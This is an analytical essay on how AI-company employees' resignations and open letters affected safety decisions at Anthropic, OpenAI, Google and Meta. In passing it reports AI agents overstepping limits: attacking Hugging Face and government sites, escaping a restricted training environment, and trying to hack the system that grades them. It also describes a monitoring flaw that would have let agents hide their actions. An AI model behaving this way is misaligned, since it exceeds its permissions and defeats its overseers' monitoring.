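The evidence from hiring is also mixed. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, Anthropic tripled in size over a year and its number of technical jobs kept growing, although about a third of its machine-learning managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the Anthropic study's finding that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. If other companies do the same, there will be fewer experienced people to hire in a few years, which would strengthen the position of those already in senior jobs.

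The model from the previous section, in which a refusal makes each key researcher 25 percentage points more likely to leave, shows how automation could either increase or reduce employees' leverage.

| Hypothetical case | Key researchers | Cost of each departure | Expected loss if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | $30 million | $300 million |
| Each researcher directs five times as much work | 40 | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
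| The company needs only eight such researchers | 8 | $150 million | $300 million |
| Models can cover for most of what a departing researcher did | 8 | $10 million | $20 million |

Anthropic in 2026 seems closest to the second case, since it was still hiring while each person produced more. Its senior researchers may therefore have had more leverage than before. But caution also meant giving up more and more progress. If research moves twice as fast, a one-month pause loses as much progress as a two-month pause used to.

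A smaller group could agree on demands more easily, but a company that needs only eight people can select them for their loyalty and pay them enormous sums. Automation may also weaken the ties between colleagues. An Anthropic employee quoted by Favaro and Clark said people used to ask each other for small favours. Asking Claude was faster, but each request was "a lost bid for human collaboration". Employees who rarely need each other's help may find it harder to organise.

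Eventually a company might not need its researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will reach roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team with no AI. A company at that stage might still want both people and AI, but a mass resignation would no longer stop its research.

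The forecast relies more on METR's report than on any other source, so the date is very uncertain. But if leverage rises before it collapses, employees who save their strongest threat for a later emergency may find it no longer works.

### The facts in dispute

Optimists and sceptics disagree partly about values, such as how much say unelected experts should have. They also disagree about these questions of fact:

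- When safety-minded employees resign, does the company change course, or replace them and carry on?
- Can employees who object from inside win measures that cost their employer time or money, even if they accept the race argument?
- Will staff take the same risks for safety as for their pay, their colleagues or a chief executive?
- Do insiders' warnings change decisions when no law or outside body backs them?
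- Do scarce researchers choose employers for their safety record, and do companies notice when they lose people over it?
- Does wealth make employees freer to object, or give them more reason to keep quiet?

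## Do resignations change what companies do?

Safety-minded researchers have been leaving frontier AI companies over disagreements about safety since at least 2020. To judge what each departure achieved, we need to know what the company changed afterwards, whether it would have made the change anyway, and whether the change lasted.

### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. Several colleagues soon joined him at Anthropic, including Tom Brown, the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work. Amodei has since said that continuing to argue with someone else's vision is unproductive and that people with their own vision should pursue it, which in Hirschman's terms means giving up on voice and choosing exit.

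OpenAI lost several of the people who worked on what was then its most capable model within a few months. The company still finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. It might have moved faster if they had stayed, but there is no public sign that it dropped a project or delayed a release because they left.

The employees who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had more effect through their new company than through the resignations themselves. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 and kept it for safety research, giving up the chance to launch a chatbot before OpenAI did. It released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

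Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the wider strategy a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He describes one way this works in a follow-up essay, quoted at length by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

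Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example, and that this makes its rivals race too. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) was describing Anthropic as the company winning the AI race.

Anthropic also dropped its most demanding promise, which was to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. It did so in February 2026 and gave the race argument as its reason, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). The founders' exit from OpenAI gave them control of a new company but did little to restrain OpenAI, and competition later weakened the limits they had set for themselves.

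### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways for people to control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Keeping this promise would have taken scarce chips away from products.

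Sutskever and Leike announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. Sutskever made no complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike wrote three days later that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

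OpenAI dissolved the team within days and spread its remaining members across other research groups. Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. On 28 May OpenAI announced a board committee on safety and security, with Altman as a member, and said it had begun training its next frontier model. That September the company made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay launches.

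The committee may have been a concession, but a power to delay launches does not constrain a company until somebody uses it. OpenAI was also under pressure that month over contracts that stopped former employees from criticising it, so Leike's resignation was only one possible reason for the change. Leike had wanted computing power, but OpenAI had already failed to keep its 20% promise when he resigned, and his departure did not make the company keep the promise or publicly renew it.

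Leike joined Anthropic two weeks later, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June. OpenAI had lost its two most senior advocates for safety work, as Hirschman's account of exit would predict.

### Two resignations in February 2026

The resignations that Barrett reported in February 2026 drew attention to Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that it is hard to let one's values govern one's actions, but he did not ask Anthropic to reverse any particular decision. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected more specifically, in a New York Times essay, to advertising in ChatGPT, which the company had begun testing that week.

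OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Later the same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development. There is no evidence that Sharma's departure was connected to that decision, but the departure did not prevent it.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. That July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, the agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading its performance.

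OpenAI's 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited this incident as evidence of growing risk. It also cited early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Heath (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

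Reports disagree about when OpenAI halted training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the first halt in July, while an AFP report in The Straits Times describes a two-week halt in August. Either way, the halt was over before Coxon resigned. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It had also released Astra by then or soon afterwards.

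Nolan reports that Anthropic had also paused some training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its own models. The two companies' leaders were already talking about slowing down. Amodei was one of more than a thousand people who signed a July petition asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for "extreme caution" and for governments to make international coordination a top priority.

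### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, but criticised them for accepting the race argument. According to The Straits Times, he thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine. But he believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

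He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because pressure to race leads people to skip steps in overseeing their models. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pushing ahead.

Coxon was therefore objecting to the race itself rather than exposing a particular failure that Anthropic could fix. No single company could do what he wanted, so it is hard to judge his resignation by whether his employer gave in.

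His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the total at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the figure for Leike's 2024 resignation post, which implies about six million for Leike. X counts each time it displays a post, so the number of people who read either one will be much lower.

Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly supported him without resigning. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI, meaning AI more capable than people, do what people intend. He added that the company was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from current models low.

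Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", stressing that he was speaking for himself. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them.

Their agreement made Coxon harder to dismiss as a new employee who had misunderstood the company. It may also have reassured managers, because both of them stayed.

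### The weeks after the resignation

Most of the dates below come from *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The date of OpenAI's September containment failure comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the date training restarted comes from Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

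| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and posts his warning. |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident in which a Claude model reached outside systems during a test. |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development and promises access for outside evaluators. Altman agrees and makes the same promise. |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gets out of a restricted training environment. |
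| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Hours later it pauses training of its most capable models. |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. |
| 29 September | President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign a safety accord at the White House. |
| During September | Republican senators block attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. |
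| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training. |

Amodei's essay appeared only four days after Coxon's post, but it committed Anthropic to less than its title suggests. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It meant taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and letting outsiders confirm that a company had done so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
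2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman called this a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not announce similar commitments, according to Lau and colleagues.

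Evaluators with this kind of access may find things a company would prefer to keep private, so the promise carries some risk. But it does not itself slow development, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published about its research in October. The later steps could slow development much more, but they depend on other companies and governments. Amodei thought developers could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time.

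The promise also had a partial precedent. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research had done a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

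### How long OpenAI's pause lasted

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for six days, from 25 September to 1 October. That was less than half as long as the two-week halt that AFP reported in August, before Coxon resigned.

OpenAI used the pause in training to strengthen its defences. Reuters reports that the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before training resumed. Condon reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as other issues emerged.

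A new rule about when training may continue could matter more than the six-day pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results it achieves. Ideally, OpenAI said, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But it called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to put its guidelines into practice. If OpenAI eventually stops a run because the documentation is inadequate, that would show the change had lasted beyond the pause.

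Refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it. The company could recover much of the lost income by releasing a safer successor.

### What the resignation can take credit for

Coxon's resignation cannot explain the earlier pauses and is a poor explanation for the one in September. Condon reports that OpenAI paused hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI itself linked the pause to the model that had escaped five days earlier. The company had responded to the Hugging Face incident in much the same way before Coxon was publicly known.

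Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives, to keep releases on schedule, had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. If the report is right, OpenAI had been warned but acted only after a model escaped.

Coxon's influence on Amodei's essay is harder to rule out. Amodei gives two reasons, AI's growing ability to build better AI and the Hugging Face attack, and both had worried him for months. Altman likewise said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Amodei had also signed the July petition, so he didn't need Coxon to persuade him that a slowdown was desirable.

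But someone can hold a view for months and publish it only when the public is paying attention. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. Senior employees had publicly said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, so silence from its chief executive would have been awkward. The resignation may well have brought the essay forward or made its promises firmer. Either would be a real but modest effect, and there is no direct evidence of either.

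Timing alone proves little. California's governor signed two bills on independent AI evaluators and auditors on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature had already passed both. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also introduced their bill to suspend AI development before the post.

The evidence that the resignation influenced the debate in Congress is stronger. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported several new bipartisan efforts in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. He wrote that the warnings had also revived proposals such as a bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut an AI system down. The incidents also influenced the debate. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote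 on their bill to evaluate AI systems, they said that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger.

None of this produced a binding federal law that month. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Republican senators blocked an attempt to pass the two safety bills quickly. The bills could still pass later, but supporters still had to find the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate.

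The White House accord was voluntary, and companies that joined promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. At least four of these companies were neither Coxon's most recent employer nor named in his post. But all six had faced a month of news about rogue agents, and Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. Coxon's warning helped keep AI risk in the news, but it was one of several influences on the accord.

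Coxon's warning had a more traceable effect in New York. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to testify on 5 October. The other expected witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. Resigning got Coxon a public hearing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives because Menin's office had warned that it might subpoena them. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of penalties recovered from AI companies.

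### Lost labour and public attention

A resignation can put pressure on a company by depriving it of the person's work or by drawing public attention to what the person says. The company loses most when an experienced leader leaves, even quietly. A junior researcher's departure may barely delay training but still attract a huge audience.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so his departure may well have cost the company less than the $30 million assumed for each key researcher in the earlier hypothetical example. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic's listing could value it at nearly $2 trillion. If a scandal had lowered that valuation by 0.1%, shareholders would have lost nearly $2 billion. A company about to sell shares might therefore worry far more about a resignation letter than about the vacancy. But Anthropic listed in November, and there is no evidence that Coxon's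 warning reduced the price.

Earlier departures suggest that losing people is rarely enough to change what a company does. OpenAI lost the group that founded Anthropic, and later the leaders of its Superalignment team, and kept building more capable models. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in the spring of 2026, after more than two years there, and the move attracted little public attention. OpenAI probably lost more of his accumulated knowledge then than Anthropic did when he left in September. Yet OpenAI's chief executive publicly promised outside evaluators more access only four days after Coxon left Anthropic. The loss of his labour can't explain that promise, although the summer's incidents can.

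Public attention has limits as a check on companies because it fades, and because a chief executive can sometimes satisfy the public by agreeing with the critic, as Altman did in 2024 and Amodei did in 2026.

The two routes can also work together. A widely read resignation may prompt colleagues to leave or candidates to turn down offers, so managers may respond to publicity because they fear losing more staff. A company's hiring and departure figures would help show whether this happened. If researchers began leaving Anthropic or refusing its offers in unusual numbers after 8 September, and managers then promised those same people safer practices, fear of losing staff would be a plausible reason. Publicity would better explain any such promises if staffing barely changed while journalists, customers and legislators demanded answers.

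Comparing departures that differ in only one respect would help show why companies respond to resignations. If companies changed course after quiet resignations by people who were hard to replace, that would be evidence that losing labour matters. An equal response to famous resignations by people they could easily replace would instead point to public attention. A third useful comparison would be a company that faced the same headlines but lost nobody. Incidents complicate all these comparisons, so the best test would be a widely read resignation in a period when no AI model had recently broken into a computer system.

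Internal records could also settle what happened in September. Dated drafts of Amodei's essay would show whether he had decided before 8 September to promise evaluators access, and messages between executives might show whom they were worried about. Some of these records may become public. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services have proposed a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the subscribers' lawyers will want to know exactly when and why the companies decided to slow down.

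## Do open letters and internal objections change company decisions?

Employees who sign a letter keep their jobs, unlike those who resign, and they share the risk with the other signers, since a company can sideline one critic far more easily than a thousand. But they give up less than those who resign, so managers may doubt that they would do anything more if the company refused their request.

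### Why people sign together

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how groups with almost identical opinions can behave very differently. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten workers at an AI company are considering a letter that asks for longer safety tests. One will sign alone, another will sign after one colleague has, a third will sign after two have, and so on up to the tenth, who will sign only after the other nine. The first signature leads to the second, which leads to the third, until all ten have signed.

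Now suppose the worker with a threshold of one resigned the week before. The first worker still signs, but each of the other eight won't sign until there are at least two names. The letter ends with one signature, although the nine remaining workers are as willing to sign as before.

| Worker missing | Final number of signatures |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| Threshold 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 1 | 1 |
| Threshold 4 | 4 |
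| Threshold 9 | 9 |

The number of signatures can therefore be a poor guide to what employees think. A manager who sees one name may conclude that only one person cares. The model also adds to Hirschman's worry about exit, since the first people to leave may be the employees who would have started the letter.

Organisers can get around this problem by collecting names privately and publishing only when they have enough, so that nobody has to be the first to sign publicly. They can also accept anonymous signatures from people whose employment they have checked. Recruiting somebody senior early makes signing safer for everyone else.

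The chain also depends on people knowing what their colleagues think. Ten researchers may each believe that their company is moving too fast while assuming that the other nine disagree. A public list of names corrects that mistake for all of them at once. It also makes their agreement common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Employees of Google and OpenAI had made a similar argument that February in a letter about military contracts, which Reece quotes. They accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and wrote: "That strategy only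 works if none of us know where the others stand."

### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is still the best-known success for an employee letter in the technology industry. The letter asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the company's work on the drone-video programme and to publish and enforce a policy that Google would never build technology for war. More than 3,000 employees had signed by early April and about 4,000 eventually did, roughly 5% of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company. About a dozen people resigned.

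On 1 June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles in which it said it would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the signers had asked for, because Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

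Ending the contract cost Google little. According to press reports at the time, the head of Google's cloud business told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, while Alphabet's revenue that year was about $137 billion. Leaked emails suggested that managers had hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, which would have been a larger loss, but still a small one for Alphabet. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

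Google may have lost more business because of its principles than by giving up the earlier contract. That October, it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. However, Google also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job, so it might not have won anyway.

In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making it. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. By then, governments were spending much more on military AI than in 2018, so keeping the pledge would have meant giving up much more business.

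Google had also made protest harder. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that after Maven the company cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees could no longer see as easily how many colleagues agreed with them. In Granovetter's model, that is enough to stop a letter even if nobody has changed their mind.

By May 2026 Google had a new AI deal with the Pentagon. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Fortune that some colleagues thought it fundamentally clashed with DeepMind's values. The main organised response was a letter to management with around a thousand signatures, about a quarter as many as the 2018 Maven letter, although Alphabet's workforce had more than doubled since then. Some of the drop in signatures may reflect a real change in opinion, because new employees had joined a company that already sold services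 to the military.

### Former employees and OpenAI's nonprofit

Former employees have less leverage than current ones because the company has already lost their labour, but they can still tell a court or a regulator what they saw.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares but given up control.

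In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that removing the nonprofit's control would violate the organisation's mission. They said OpenAI's leaders had used this control to reassure staff and to recruit people who worried about safety. Later that month, former employees joined academics and nonprofit leaders in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Fortune, they asked the two officials to halt the restructuring, demand more transparency and make sure the nonprofit stayed in charge. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would be strengthened and that its new structure would resemble that of Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

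On 5 May, less than four weeks after the brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Sam Altman said the decision followed conversations with civic leaders and with the offices of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both offices could have gone to court to stop the plan because attorneys general oversee charities in their states.

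The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 on terms both officials accepted. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%. Its safety committee could still stop a release. Investors received ordinary shares without the old cap on returns, which was a large part of what OpenAI had wanted from the change.

The former employees probably helped, because they could describe from experience how OpenAI had used its promises. But Musk, other nonprofits and several prominent academics also opposed the plan, and only the attorneys general could threaten to block it. This supports the sceptics' view that insiders' knowledge has the most effect when somebody with legal authority is willing to act on it.

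### The 2026 letters on military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept terms allowing "any lawful use" of their models in classified work, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

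Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". As quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, it urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses. Addressing both companies was sensible because if only Google's staff had objected, the Pentagon could have bought from OpenAI, and managers at each company could have told their employees that refusing would achieve nothing.

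The letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder counted about 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March and reported that Google and OpenAI employees had filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. The Decoder also described a separate letter from more than 100 Google AI employees to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist.

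Nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed the letter, but it didn't keep the company from making a deal with the Pentagon. Altman announced the agreement hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to Hvylya's summary of a report in The Atlantic. Earlier that week, he had said that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, but he was already negotiating. Fortune reported that OpenAI lost at least one person over the dispute, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work.

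The signers had asked for two limits, not a boycott of the Pentagon, so a deal could still give them part of what they wanted if the final contracts contained those limits in a form the companies could enforce. But they had also asked the companies to stand together, and that failed within hours. Refusing a deal would have been risky, since the Pentagon had just shown that it would punish a company for saying no.

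### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The statement warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed".

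The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it. The statement did not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it.

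In this respect it was much milder than the open letter of March 2023, which called on all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, mostly from outside the leading companies, and none of those companies did so. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) contrasts the two campaigns and explains that the organisers of the new one checked that signers worked at AI companies by requiring a work email address or proof of employment, such as a photograph of their staff badge.

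The signature counts below come from a copy of the public list saved on the first day, the statement's website, Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and the software developer Simon Willison.

| Date (2026) | Signatures |
|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 |
| 28 or 29 July | 1,171 |
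| 29 July | 1,224 |
| About 30 July | More than 1,290 |
| 2 August | 1,324 |

About 86% of those who had signed by 2 August were on the list by the end of the first day. The organisers had evidently gathered many of the names in advance, so most signers did not have to wait to see whether colleagues would sign publicly.

On that first day the list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. One of the Anthropic signers was Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later. Signers ranged from chief scientists to a recruiter and a public-sector sales executive. That evening Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to roughly estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high because some of the Google signers worked outside DeepMind.

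The executives who signed were more striking than the percentages. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, also signed. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

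Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The mild wording helped to attract this support. Mowshowitz argued that the statement came close to the best trade-off between how much a letter says and how many important people will sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI, thought it was "softpedaling" because it said only that a better future was "not guaranteed", when experts were arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was nearer 2% or 90%. In Granovetter's terms, a blunter text would have raised many people's thresholds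 for signing, and some of the executives might never have signed.

### Mark Zuckerberg's objection

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opposing argument in the Wall Street Journal on the same day as the statement, titled *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026). He argued that the most important question about superintelligence was who would have access to it. He proposed giving it to everyone and letting people and institutions balance one another's power, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

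He made the case at greater length on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He warned that any policy delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

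This is a serious objection to some ways of pacing AI. An agreement among a few companies and governments would give them a great deal of control over everyone else, and they might use a safety rule to keep competitors out. But the lawyer example works because courts let each side answer the other. A balance of power offers less protection if attacking is much easier than defending, or if a self-improving system gets far ahead before others can respond. Zuckerberg partly accepted the point about self-improving systems, writing that companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if such a system showed signs of harmful behaviour. They could do that more easily if the tools the signers wanted already existed.

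Platformer observed that his policy proposals matched Meta's commercial interests. Critics said the same of the other side. Huxiu quoted a commenter who asked whether the leading American companies wanted to change the rules because Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had caught up with them.

### Is a letter to the government pressure on the employer?

*Pacing the Frontier* made no requests of the companies, and no signer threatened to leave. Anthropic's chief executive signed it. OpenAI's Altman told reporters that the company's researchers had helped shape the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). An earlier Axios report, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), credits OpenAI itself with helping to shape the language.

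If researchers wrote the text and executives joined because their absence would have looked bad, employees pushed executives into taking a public position. If executives helped write it from the start, it was closer to a lobbying document signed by a thousand employees. Executives had a reason to lobby at the time. The Information reported on the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had formed an alliance in Washington, as the Trump administration was finishing its framework for evaluating frontier models.

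Both accounts may be partly true. Managers and employees can want the same thing, and a government may take a joint request more seriously. But employees' willingness to sign a letter that their chief executive has also signed shows little about whether they would defy that executive. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, including some at Anthropic. The anonymous signers may have worried more about future employers or public abuse than about their own managers.

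Meta is the best test of employee pressure, because its employees were supporting something their chief executive seemed to oppose. There is little sign that they changed his mind, since he repeated his warning about delays in an essay two weeks later. In the same essay, he announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review each release against them. This could become a real constraint, but he presented it as part of his argument against leaving such decisions to one person, and nothing connects it to the 62 signers.

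The statement could still put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI later. Both companies have now said publicly that the world may need to slow AI down, so their employees can quote those words if managers resist a workable plan. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Amodei and Altman took a small step in that direction in September when they promised to give outside evaluators more access, though by then the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation had added to the pressure.

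### Objections inside the companies

Employees who object internally can be more specific than those who sign a public letter, because they can discuss unreleased models and unpublished test results. But they lack the protection of a public list of signatories, and outsiders seldom learn what they asked for.

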